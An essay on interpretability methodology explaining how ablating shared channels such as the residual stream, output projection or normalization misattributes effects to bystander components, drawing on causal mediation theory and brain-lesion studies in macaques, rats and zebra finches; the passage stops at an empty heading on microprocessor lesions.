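# Ablating shared channels: how blunt interventions blame the wrong component

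## What ablation is and what counts as a shared channel

In an ablation, a researcher disables one part of a trained neural network, runs the network again on the same task, and takes the drop in performance as a measure of what that part contributed. The drop can be a poor measure. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) removed a group of blocks from a trained network that labels positions along a chromosome, and accuracy fell about eight times as far as it did when Tian trained the network without those blocks from the start. The blocks contained part of a route that brought information about the whole sequence to every position, so removing them also removed that part of the route.

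### The parts of a transformer

Most work on the problem concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a form suited to analyzing its parts. An embedding turns each token of the text (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP layers consist of simple units called neurons and work on each position separately. An unembedding then turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

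Each attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel. For every position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. The sum is a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. At the word "Peace" in "Nobel Peace", a head might put nearly all its weight on "Nobel" and so carry information from there to "Peace".

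The heads' results then go through the output projection, a single matrix that multiplies all of them stacked together. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix splits into one block per head, so that

W_O · [r₁, r₂, …] = W_O¹r₁ + W_O²r₂ + …

where r₁ is the result of the first head and W_O¹ is that head's block of the matrix. On paper, then, the heads are independent and their contributions simply add. In software the multiplication usually happens in one go, and each number that comes out is a sum that can include a term from every head. Before the projection a researcher can pick out one head by its place in the stack. After it, that is no longer possible.

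The projection's output is added to the residual stream, the running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it by adding its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing and all layers communicate through it. Layers can keep their signals separate by using different directions in the vector space, and a signal stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. But the stream has few dimensions for the number of neurons that use it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, there are about 100 neurons before that point for every dimension of the stream, and about 100 after it.

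Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. A normalization layer takes a value x, subtracts the mean μ of some set of values, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

The components that the statistic connects depend on which values go into the set. In a transformer, as Tian notes, the set lies within a single token position, so the statistic connects all the components that have written to that position. If one large contribution disappears, σ changes, and every other contribution reaches the next layer at a different scale. In Tian's network the set ran along the whole sequence, so the statistic connected distant positions as well. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis because it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but ablation can change that scaling.

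### Ablation and its replacement values

A component is any part of a system that a researcher can intervene on separately. How large it is depends on the researcher. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes may be whole layers, attention heads or single neurons, and they also count residual streams among the components. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component A in a model M as

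Δ = P(M without A) − P(M)

where P is the average loss on the task under study, so that a larger Δ means more damage. Everything in the model except A stays fixed. That condition separates ablation from retraining, in which the rest of the network can adapt to the absence. Papers that propose new architectures often call retraining "ablation" too. Tian keeps the word for the trained network, because the two procedures answer different questions.

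Ablation has to replace a component's output with some other value, because the network can't run without one. Zero is the simplest choice, but as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, it has no special meaning for an activation (an intermediate value inside the network). It may also be a value the component never takes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes the harm to the residual stream, which every component reads from and writes to. Zeroing a component that has nothing to do with the task can therefore push later components, which may be the ones that matter, outside their normal range. The other usual choices are the component's mean over a set of reference inputs and its value on another input drawn at random. The mean disrupts later components less, because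 they still receive whatever the reference inputs have in common.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination that never occurred in training. To estimate the effect of spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least harm and compared it with the usual replacements in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero, 17.7% of the loss under a random other input's value, and 33.0% of the loss under the mean.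 The best constant carries no information about the input either, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing. On that reading, spoofing accounts for nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score on this task.

Activation patching replaces a component's internal value on one input with the value it took on another. The researcher picks a second input that differs from the first in one respect, so the change in the output reflects that difference rather than anything the two inputs share.

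The terms "ablation" and "patching" overlap in the literature. Heimersheim and Nanda give "resample ablation" as a synonym for activation patching, and Li and Janson mention that some authors call any such replacement patching. The two differ in the purpose of the new value, which is meant to carry no information about the current input in ablation and to differ from the original in a known way in patching.

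### Shared channels and bystanders

A shared channel is a route that carries the signals of several components at once, such as the residual stream, the output projection, or a normalization statistic. A bystander is a component that does not perform the computation under study but shares a channel with the components that do.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a clear case while auditing code that was supposed to zero one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time. The code erased a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after the output projection, where each number already mixes contributions from all twelve heads of the layer. Suppose head 3 copies a word the task needs, and the code erases the slice labeled "head 7". This removes part of head 3's signal and impairs the copying, but the results table lists the loss under head 7, which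 had no part in the copying. To remove only head 7, the code has to zero that head's slice of the projection's input.

Huang's correction is a targeted ablation, which removes one component's own contribution and leaves the shared channel working. A whole-channel ablation disables the channel itself, or a component together with the channel it contains. Whole-channel ablation is fine when researchers report it as such, and Kramár and colleagues have good reason to list the residual stream as something one can intervene on. It becomes a problem when researchers disable the channel but report that they ablated another component.

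Channels also run between agents, which are programs that each run a language model and work together on a task. For example, a group of agents might solve problems by posting to a common message board, with one agent that only collects the posts and passes them on. Removing that agent makes the group fail, even though the agent solved none of the problems. A channel can also be less visible, as when a sender agent passes internal states to a receiver in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). The paper measures the importance of each of the sender's 1,152 attention heads by the accuracy of the whole sender–receiver pipeline. The experiment silenced about 5% of the heads at a time, in 200 combinations. It silenced them before the sender's output projection, so the projection and the link to the receiver kept working for the other heads.

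### Three claims from one measurement

Researchers use ablation scores to support three claims of very different strength: that the output depends on the ablated component, that this component computes the behaviour, and that only this component computes it.

An imaginary circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows the difference between an output depending on a component and that component computing it. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination of the two words into a high score for "Prize". Disabling either the head or the neuron removes the completion, so someone who tested only one could easily conclude that it alone was responsible. Whether the head "computes" the completion depends partly on what the word means, since the head only moves a word, but the ablation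 score doesn't help decide.

Zeroing the residual stream at "Peace", between the two layers of the same circuit, makes "Prize" disappear as completely as before, even though the stream does no processing. A researcher would see the same total loss after ablating a component that does the whole computation, one that does a single step of it, or one that only carries information between steps.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the example of refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. If changing the activations at some layer alters how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written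 to get round the refusal). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of effect causal relevance and distinguish it from a component's causal role. They argue that to establish the role, a researcher has to name the operation the component is supposed to perform and use it to predict where the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should not.

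Huang sorts claims about a component into five ascending levels: correlation, decodability (whether one can read a piece of information from the component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. After correcting the code, Huang found five heads whose removal hurt performance on a word-copying task more than removing comparable heads did. Huang classifies this result as an intervention effect, the third level, and does not claim that the heads compute the copying.

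Other authors give ablation more credit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls ablation and patching the "gold standard" for localization. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, argue that if removing a head degrades performance, the head must have been contributing causally. This is fair as a claim about dependence when the ablation is clean, and it is much more than one can learn from watching activations. But Kadem and Zheng concede that components are often not independent, because heads interact through the residual stream and normalization couples what they write. If so, a head's score can include losses that occur elsewhere.

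Over-attribution means crediting a component with more of an effect than its own computation produces. It usually happens in the step from claiming that the output depends on the component to claiming that the component computes the behaviour. The measured loss is still real. Tian's network did lose the accuracy that the ablation reported, but Tian concludes that the loss was attributed to the wrong component. Sometimes even the first claim is unsupported. In the code that Huang audited, the slices did not correspond to any single head, so their scores could not show that the output depended on the head in the label. When a replacement value spoofs the later layers, the output may still depend on the component, but less than the score suggests.

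### Where the scores are used

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists circuit discovery, attribution and the evaluation of unlearning (checking whether a model has lost something its developers tried to remove) as work that infers a component's contribution from ablations. Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of components that is sufficient for a behaviour, and a bystander with a high ablation score can end up in that set. Each intervention needs its own run of the model, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing whole blocks takes far fewer runs, but it adds to the risk because a block is more likely than a neuron to contain a shared channel.

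In pruning, engineers remove components that seem not to matter, to make a model smaller and faster. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* does this for single tasks, and found that good performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. A score inflated by a shared channel can likewise keep a component in the model, where it adds to the cost of running it. Tian makes the point about design too, since ablations help decide which parts of an architecture are kept in the next one.

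Blaming the wrong component matters most when the aim is to find which part of a model produces an unwanted behaviour. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment by Basile and colleagues in which suppressing 32 attention heads cut toxic output by 34 to 51%, much more than suppressing randomly chosen heads did. They take this as a sign that undesirable behaviour may be located in specific heads. They may be right, but the result shows only that toxic output depends on those heads. Suppressing them would have much the same effect if they passed on content that other components had produced. In that case, a developer who edited the heads would leave the source in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability methods to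 make models safer.

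## How removing a shared channel misassigns its effects

### Two worked examples

The numbers in these two examples are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A network scores 10 on a task where guessing scores 3. A block K adds 1 point through its own computation, and the other 6 come from components whose signals reach the output only through a channel inside K. Deleting K together with the channel lowers the score by 7. Deleting only what K itself adds, and leaving the channel open, lowers it by 1. If a paper reports that K contributes 7 points, 6 of those points come from other components.

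Deleting the other components while K stays in place lowers performance by 6 points. The scores for K and for the others then add up to 13, although the network performs only 7 points above guessing. The six points that pass through the channel are counted twice, once at their source and once in the channel. A total like this suggests that one component's score includes another's contribution, but it doesn't prove that the method is at fault. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, deleting either the head or the neuron eliminates the whole completion, because both do a necessary step.

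In the other example, components A and B write to the residual stream in perpendicular directions. A writes 3 and B writes 4, so the combined vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. A simplified normalization step divides the vector by its length, and a later layer reads how much of the result lies in A's direction, which is 3/5 = 0.6. Without B, the length is 3 and the reading is 3/3 = 1.0. Removing B raises the reading by two thirds even though B writes nothing in A's direction. A researcher could easily conclude that B suppresses A's signal, but the reading rises because the normalization step divides by a smaller length.

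### What goes into a measured loss

A measured loss can contain four things:

measured loss = own contribution + severed signals + damage from unfamiliar values − self-repair

For K, the component's own contribution is 1 and the severed signals of other components are 6. The damage from unfamiliar values is largely what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the replacement misleads later layers. Replacing an activation with its mean can still cause spoofing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the center of the circle, which the pair never occupies. Self-repair, in which the remaining components change and make up part of the loss, lowers the measured figure.

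The change in A's reading is harder to classify, because removing B rescales A's signal without cutting it off. If the later layer always received readings near 0.6 in training and fails at 1.0, the resulting loss is damage from an unfamiliar value. If 1.0 is an ordinary reading for that layer, the change belongs with the severed signals, because removing B altered another component's contribution.

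The equation lists what to look for, but it can't be solved from a single ablation, which gives only one number for four unknowns. A measured loss of 1 could come from a component that contributes 1, or from one that contributes 5 in a network that recovers 4.

When components interact, the size of each term also depends on which components have already been removed. If a researcher deletes K with its channel first, performance falls by 7, and deleting the other components causes no further drop. In the opposite order, deleting the others lowers performance by 6 and deleting K lowers it by 1. Similarly, removing A lowers its reading by 0.6 while B is present and by 1.0 once B is gone.

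Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this dependence on order in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Li and Janson used. Earlier research had assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to the circuit for this task. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, and took replacement values from prompts in which no name repeats. Replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the gap by 1.44. Replacing the same 118 after the circuit's own heads had been replaced raised it by 1.08, so whether those heads help or hurt depends on which other heads are still intact.

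Vaidvanathan and colleagues write the loss from removing two groups of components as the sum of the separate losses plus a cross-interaction. In GPT-2 small, the separate losses were 4.75 for the circuit and 1.44 for the rest, and the cross-interaction was −2.52, so the loss from removing every head was only 3.68. For K and the other components, the same sum is 7 + 6 − 6 = 7, where the −6 corrects for the double counting. With more components, the sum has one such term for every combination of two or more, or about 67 million terms for the circuit's 26 heads alone.

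### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that asks how much of an effect travels through some intermediate variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define its basic quantities for neural networks. Let x be a reference input, x′ the input under study, Z a component, and Y the output. Y(x′, Z(x)) is the output on x′ when a researcher holds Z at the value it has on x. Then

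total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x)

indirect effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x)

The direct effect travels around Z and the indirect effect travels through it.

On a reference input where neither block K nor the other components add anything, the score is 3. The total effect relative to this input is 7. If Z is everything that leaves K, including the channel, the indirect effect is 7 and the direct effect is 0. If Z is only K's own output, the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 6. Both analyses are correct, but an indirect effect includes everything that passes through Z, wherever it originated. A researcher can therefore measure the 7 correctly and still be wrong to attribute it all to K.

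With A and B the effects no longer add up. Take a reference input on which neither writes anything and the reading is 0. (Real normalization layers add a small constant to the divisor, so this is well defined.) The total effect is 0.6. The direct effect around B is 1.0, because A then writes alone. The indirect effect through B is 0, since B alone puts nothing in A's direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the discrepancy the interaction:

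total = indirect + direct + interaction

0.6 = 0 + 1.0 − 0.4

The whole effect of removing B is interaction with A.

They also prove that the two directions of activation patching measure different quantities. Inserting a component's value from the studied input into a run on the reference input gives the indirect effect alone, which is 0 for B. Inserting the reference value into a run on the studied input gives the indirect effect plus the interaction, which is −0.4 for B. The second direction is the usual one for ranking components and the closer of the two to ablation.

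Where the output depends smoothly on the residual stream, the interaction has the form

interaction = δ_Zᵀ H δ_R

δ_Z is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_R is the change in everything that bypasses the component. H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, so it measures curvature. If everything downstream is a plain weighted sum, H is zero and so is the interaction. But normalization is curved, and every component in a transformer has signals that bypass it, because the residual stream carries earlier signals past each layer.

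How much this matters depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the two directions gave almost the same ranking of heads (rank correlation 0.996) when the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.509 on the name task, where the prompts differ more, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

A large interaction does not show that a component is a bystander. Nine heads in the name circuit contribute to the task by helping to detect the repeated name and pass on its position. Alone they have almost no effect, because their output matters only when later heads use it. All nine rank among the top 26 heads when the interaction is included, but only one does when it is left out. B's effect also appears only in combination with other components. The sign of the interaction doesn't reliably separate the two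 cases either. It is positive for the nine heads and negative for B, but if A wrote −3 and so pushed toward the wrong answer, B's would be positive too.

### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

In James Woodward's account of causation, X causes Y, roughly, if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, illustrates the difficulty with a placebo. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, and they recover because receiving treatment helps them. Taking the drug is correlated with recovery, but the experimenter's act affected recovery without acting through the drug's chemistry.

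To exclude such cases, Woodward and Hitchcock place four conditions on an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

1. I alone determines the value of X.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Let X be K's own output, Y the score, and I the deletion of K with its channel. The deletion sets K's own output to zero, as condition 1 requires. It breaks condition 2 because it also closes the channel, which lowers the score by 6 regardless of K's own output. It also breaks condition 4, because the signals that used to arrive through the channel are causes of the score. Condition 3 holds in a computer experiment, where the researcher's reasons for choosing K don't affect the score. Deleting K's own output and leaving the channel open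 satisfies all four conditions.

Now let X be K together with its channel. The same deletion is then a proper intervention, and 7 is the right answer. Whether the ablation is sound depends on which variable the researcher says it changes. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, discuss how to match real actions to interventions in a model. They suggest that an action presumably has to change a variable in the intended way and leave other aspects alone to count as an intervention on that variable. The code that Huang audited meets neither condition, since it left part of the named head's contribution in place and removed part of every other head's.

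### Is B wrongly blamed?

Removing B satisfies all four conditions. A still writes 3, and the reading changes only through B's output, so B is a cause of the reading on Woodward's account. One could object that a researcher who names B as a cause has therefore made no mistake.

The causal claim is correct. One could reject it by adopting a process theory of causation, which requires a cause to transfer energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect, since B transfers nothing into A's direction. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on these theories a gardener's failure to water a plant does not cause its death either, and double prevention, where one event stops another that would have prevented the outcome, does not count as causation. A component that silences a suppressor works by double prevention, and interpretability researchers would want to find it.

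The claim about what B computes is wrong. Replacing B's vector with any other vector of length 4 perpendicular to A leaves the reading at 0.6, so the reading depends on how much B writes and not on the content. Removing B while holding the length at 5 also leaves the reading unchanged, at 3/5. Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which the philosopher Eberhardt quotes, requires that changing the cause still changes the effect when every other variable in the set is held fixed. Once the length is one of those variables, B is not a direct cause of the reading but affects it through the length.

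So B does affect A's reading, but the ablation gives no evidence that B computes a suppression of A. Geiger and colleagues make a similar distinction for ablation in general, which tests whether a model uses a concept but not how the model uses it.

Training could, however, have led B to reduce A's effect, since writing a large vector in an unrelated direction is one way to do that. If so, a description of what B computes should include the scaling. The ablation score would be the same either way, but we could test for this by varying the input and checking whether B writes more only on inputs where A's signal should count for less.

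The size of B's effect also depends on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in non-linear systems, one has to state an effect relative to the values of the other causes. If A wrote 30 instead of 3, the reading would be 0.99 with B and 1.0 without it, so ablating B would show almost no effect.

### Where patching and ablation disagree

It is tempting to check a doubtful ablation by patching the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two can disagree even when contributions simply add and nothing interacts. The theorem concerns a network whose internal state on input x is

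F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + … + α_k(x)v_k

Each v_i is a fixed direction, and α_i(x) is the amount that a component writes in that direction on input x. Khemais calls the pair a carrier. F₀ is everything else. The network decides by the sign of a readout

s(x) = ψ(F(x)) + b

where ψ is a linear function that turns the state into a number and b is a constant. Write β_i = ψ(v_i) for the weight of carrier i in the readout. Take two inputs on which the readout has opposite signs, a donor d with s(d) > 0 and a receiver r with s(r) < 0. Then

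patching carrier i from d into r changes the readout by β_i(α_i(d) − α_i(r))

ablating carrier i on r changes it by −β_i α_i(r)

and the decision flips when the change exceeds −s(r). Patching depends on the difference between the inputs, and ablation depends on the carrier's level on the receiver alone. Neither quantity limits the other. Both are cases of replacing α_i(r) with some value c, which moves the readout by β_i(c − α_i(r)). Patching sets c to the donor's value and ablation sets it to zero.

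For the case where they differ, Khemais gives every carrier a weight of 1, a level of −0.5 on the receiver and a level of 1 on the donor. The receiver's readout is −1, and F₀ contributes the same on both inputs. The construction works for two or more carriers. With three, the receiver's readout is as follows:

| Intervention on the receiver | Readout | Does the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | |
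| Patch any one carrier | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate any one carrier | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | No |
| Ablate all three carriers | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | Yes |

Someone who counts only flipped decisions will conclude from patching that each carrier is decisive, and from ablation that each is dispensable. No component has changed its behaviour, although the result looks like self-repair. Patching moves the readout by 1.5 and ablation moves it by 0.5, so recording the readout as well as the decision would show that ablation has a smaller effect than patching, rather than none.

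Khemais saw the same pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. In a test on 20 pairs of inputs, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer 85% of the time. Ablating the weights that feed the same place left 57% of answers on the receiver's kind of input correct. This fits the theorem but isn't strong evidence for it, because the ablation still made 43% of the answers wrong and the network was tiny. The theorem also assumes that removing one carrier leaves the others unchanged. Khemais shows that this is generally false for an attention head, because removing the head changes the normalized stream that the MLP in the same layer receives.

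### Causes that single removals miss

The case of three carriers that can each be removed without changing the decision is an example of a wider problem, which Mueller traces to the counterfactual theory of causation. On this theory, C causes E only if E would not have happened without C. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so the theory implies that neither rock caused it to break.

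In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons feed a third. Either one alone raises the third neuron's activation to roughly the level that produces some behaviour. When both are active, the activation rises only slightly further because the third neuron's response levels off. Removing one neuron at a time therefore makes little difference, and a researcher who searches that way may leave both out of the explanation. Single removals can also miss backup components, which take over only after another component has failed.

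Redundancy makes a shared channel look even more important. Suppose the six points that block K carries in the example come from two components that send the same signal, either of which is sufficient. Removing either sender alone doesn't lower performance, but removing K with its channel still lowers it by 7 points, because the channel is the only part of the route without a substitute. In a table of single ablations, all 7 points would be attributed to K and none to the senders, though the senders supply six of them.

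Mueller recommends injecting activity as well as removing it, and keeping a component if removing its activity harms the behaviour or injecting it produces the behaviour. This rule would recover both senders and all three of Khemais's carriers. It would also keep the nine heads in the name circuit, because removing them harms the task even though inserting them alone does almost nothing. But it would still attribute the senders' effect to K, because injecting K's full output, which includes the senders' signal, restores all 7 points.

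It is unclear how often simultaneous redundancy occurs in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it, and that components' contributions usually add, so removing each one has a measurable effect. But researchers commonly keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold. If other components partly compensate for a component's removal, its measured effect can fall below the threshold and it is left out of the circuit, while the effect of removing the channel they share stays well above the threshold.

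## Lesions in brains and in a microprocessor

Decades before anyone ablated an attention head, neuroscientists were removing parts of monkeys' brains to find out what those parts did. Some of them blamed the wrong part for the same reason, and later experimenters worked out how to catch the mistake.

### Fibres of passage

Nerve cells send signals along fibres, many of which run through a brain region on their way between two other regions without connecting to anything there. Neuroscientists call them fibres of passage. A region that contains them is a shared channel for other regions' signals, as well as processing signals with its own cells.

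Surgeons traditionally remove a brain region by aspiration, sucking the tissue out through a fine tube, which also cuts the fibres that run through the region. Researchers make an excitotoxic lesion by injecting a poison such as ibotenic acid, which kills the cell bodies in the region but largely spares the passing fibres. Aspiration is therefore a whole-channel ablation, and an excitotoxic lesion comes close to a targeted one.

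According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, the extra cut may make no difference if the fibres mostly lead to the region the surgeon is removing anyway.

### The orbitofrontal cortex

The orbitofrontal cortex lies at the front of the brain, just above the eyes. People with damage there can become impulsive and struggle to control their emotions. Macaques whose orbitofrontal cortex had been removed by aspiration did badly at reversal learning, in which an animal must change its choice when the reward moves from one object to another. They also showed little fear of snakes. Many researchers concluded that the region holds back unsuitable responses, and this idea influenced explanations of several psychiatric disorders. A competing theory was that the region tracks the current value of a reward.

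In *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating* (2013), Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues tested both theories with excitotoxic lesions. They made about 90 injections in each hemisphere of seven macaques, destroying an average of 77% of the region. They compared these animals with 12 unoperated macaques and with three macaques from the laboratory's earlier studies that had undergone aspiration of the same region. The two kinds of lesion were about the same size.

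In the reversal learning test, each monkey chose between two objects, one of which hid half a peanut. Once the monkey chose correctly on at least 28 of 30 trials one day and 24 of 30 the next, the experimenters moved the peanut to the other object. They did this nine times. The monkeys with excitotoxic lesions switched as quickly as the unoperated ones, while those with aspiration lesions made many more errors.

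In the fear test, a monkey had to reach for food over a transparent box containing a toy snake, a toy spider or a harmless object. Monkeys with excitotoxic lesions hesitated as long as unoperated monkeys before reaching over the snake. In earlier work, monkeys with aspiration lesions had reached over it readily, but the procedures differed too much for a direct comparison.

The third test did reveal a deficit. The monkeys learned which of two foods each object went with, and then ate as much as they wanted of one food. Unoperated monkeys then mostly picked objects that went with the other food. Both groups with lesions shifted their choices less than the unoperated monkeys did, and by similar amounts. So the injections had worked, and the region's own cells do help to update values.

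Rudebeck and colleagues report that damage to another area, the ventral prefrontal cortex, impairs reversal learning and leaves valuation intact. This is their answer to the objection that a lesion might impair valuation and spare reversal learning only because reversal learning is harder to disrupt.

They then tested the fibres more directly. In three of the monkeys, two previously unoperated and one with an excitotoxic lesion, they aspirated a strip of cortex 3 mm wide along the back edge of the region, near where many passing fibres run. These monkeys made about as many reversal errors as those that had lost the whole region to aspiration, even though they had already practised the task. They also reached readily over a moving toy snake.

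| Test | Aspiration of the region | Excitotoxic lesion of the region | Aspiration of the strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | Impaired | Normal | Impaired |
| Fear of a toy snake | Reduced | Normal | Reduced |
| Updating the value of a food | Impaired | Impaired | Not tested |

In the example of block K, the valuation deficit would correspond to the one point that K contributes, and the other two deficits to the six points that pass through its channel.

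The strip result comes from only three animals, and the strip contained cells as well as fibres. Losing those cells probably doesn't explain the result by itself, because the excitotoxic lesions had killed most of the region's cells without affecting reversal learning. But some cells survived those lesions, and Rudebeck and colleagues allow that fibre damage and cell loss may act together. The imaging in *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because macaques that learned reversals showed changes in grey matter at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex and in the adjoining insula, among other places.

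It is also unclear which fibres matter. In *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) used suction to remove the orbitofrontal cortex on one side of the brain in three macaques. They then examined the anterior cingulate cortex, whose removal also impairs reversal learning, though more mildly. On the operated side, the front of this area contained less of an enzyme that marks the endings of fibres carrying acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. They did not test behaviour, so whether losing these fibres causes the reversal errors is still untested.

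A lesion that spares the fibres can also miss a real contribution. Rudebeck and colleagues found that macaques can learn reversals after losing most of the orbitofrontal cortex, but this doesn't rule out a contribution from the region in an intact brain. They suggest that it may play a minor part in reversals there, and that other structures can manage without it. Rodents and marmosets do have trouble with reversals after such lesions, although often only briefly.

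### Sudden silencing in rats and zebra finches

Even a lesion that spares every passing fibre can disturb other regions, because they lose their normal input. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* by comparing sudden silencing with permanent lesions.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. Each rat settled on its own sequence of paw movements and repeated it precisely. Earlier research had shown that rats keep this skill after their motor cortex is destroyed. When the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance dropped sharply. They estimated that the drug acted directly on a far smaller volume than the earlier lesions had destroyed. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats,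 and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even at a level too weak to make a resting rat move.

Otchy and colleagues used a drug to silence Nif in zebra finches. Nif is a small region that excites HVC, the region that controls the timing of the learned song. The birds' songs became as variable and unstructured as those of young birds just starting to learn, or of adults that have lost HVC. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, warns that a drug can leak into neighbouring tissue and inflate the impairment. To check for this, Otchy and colleagues also injected the drug just above Nif and closer to HVC, and the song did not change. When they destroyed Nif instead, the birds began singing again two days later with nearly the same song as before.

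The similarity to birds without HVC suggested that HVC stops working properly when Nif suddenly falls silent. To check this, they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC activity fell at once. The birds sang again after about an hour, but some songs were badly degraded, and HVC activity during singing looked very different from before. The song was back to normal by the second day, and by the third, any remaining difference in activity was no larger than the usual drift in such recordings. Across all 11 birds, HVC activity changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, so the current itself is unlikely to have caused the change.

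Neuroscientists usually attribute the difference between silencing and lesions to relearning instead. After a lesion, the animal has time to relearn the skill with its remaining circuits, which sudden silencing doesn't allow. On that reading, silencing is the more accurate measure, because the motor cortex normally helps to produce the lever presses and a rat without one has found another way to do them.

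Otchy and colleagues reply that their animals had no opportunity to relearn. The rats did not practise between the operation and the test, and the birds that lost Nif on both sides did not sing on the first day. Each animal also recovered its own form of the skill, which a newly learned substitute would probably not have matched. In the birds with damage on one side, the pattern of activity in HVC recovered mainly overnight.

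Otchy and colleagues propose that nerve cells adjust their own excitability until their activity returns to its usual level. They simulated HVC as a chain of cells that activate one another in turn. Without input from Nif, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early, but it recovered when the cells adjusted their firing thresholds. The real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesion, and then recovered. Otchy and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could produce the same result.

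This is good evidence against relearning through practice, but weaker evidence against compensation in general, because a brain might reorganize itself without practice. The researchers did not record from the rats' downstream circuits. Normal behaviour also does not prove that a circuit works as it did before. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory cells in a song circuit of zebra finches. The song was severely disturbed for about two months and then recovered, although the circuit's activity had only partly returned to its earlier state.

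Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the region's activity but no essential information from it, and instructive if the region supplies such information. By this definition, Nif is permissive for an adult's song, though they think it is instructive when a young bird learns to imitate. Zero-ablating a permissive component of an artificial network would cause damage that mean ablation would largely avoid.

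### Lesions in a microprocessor

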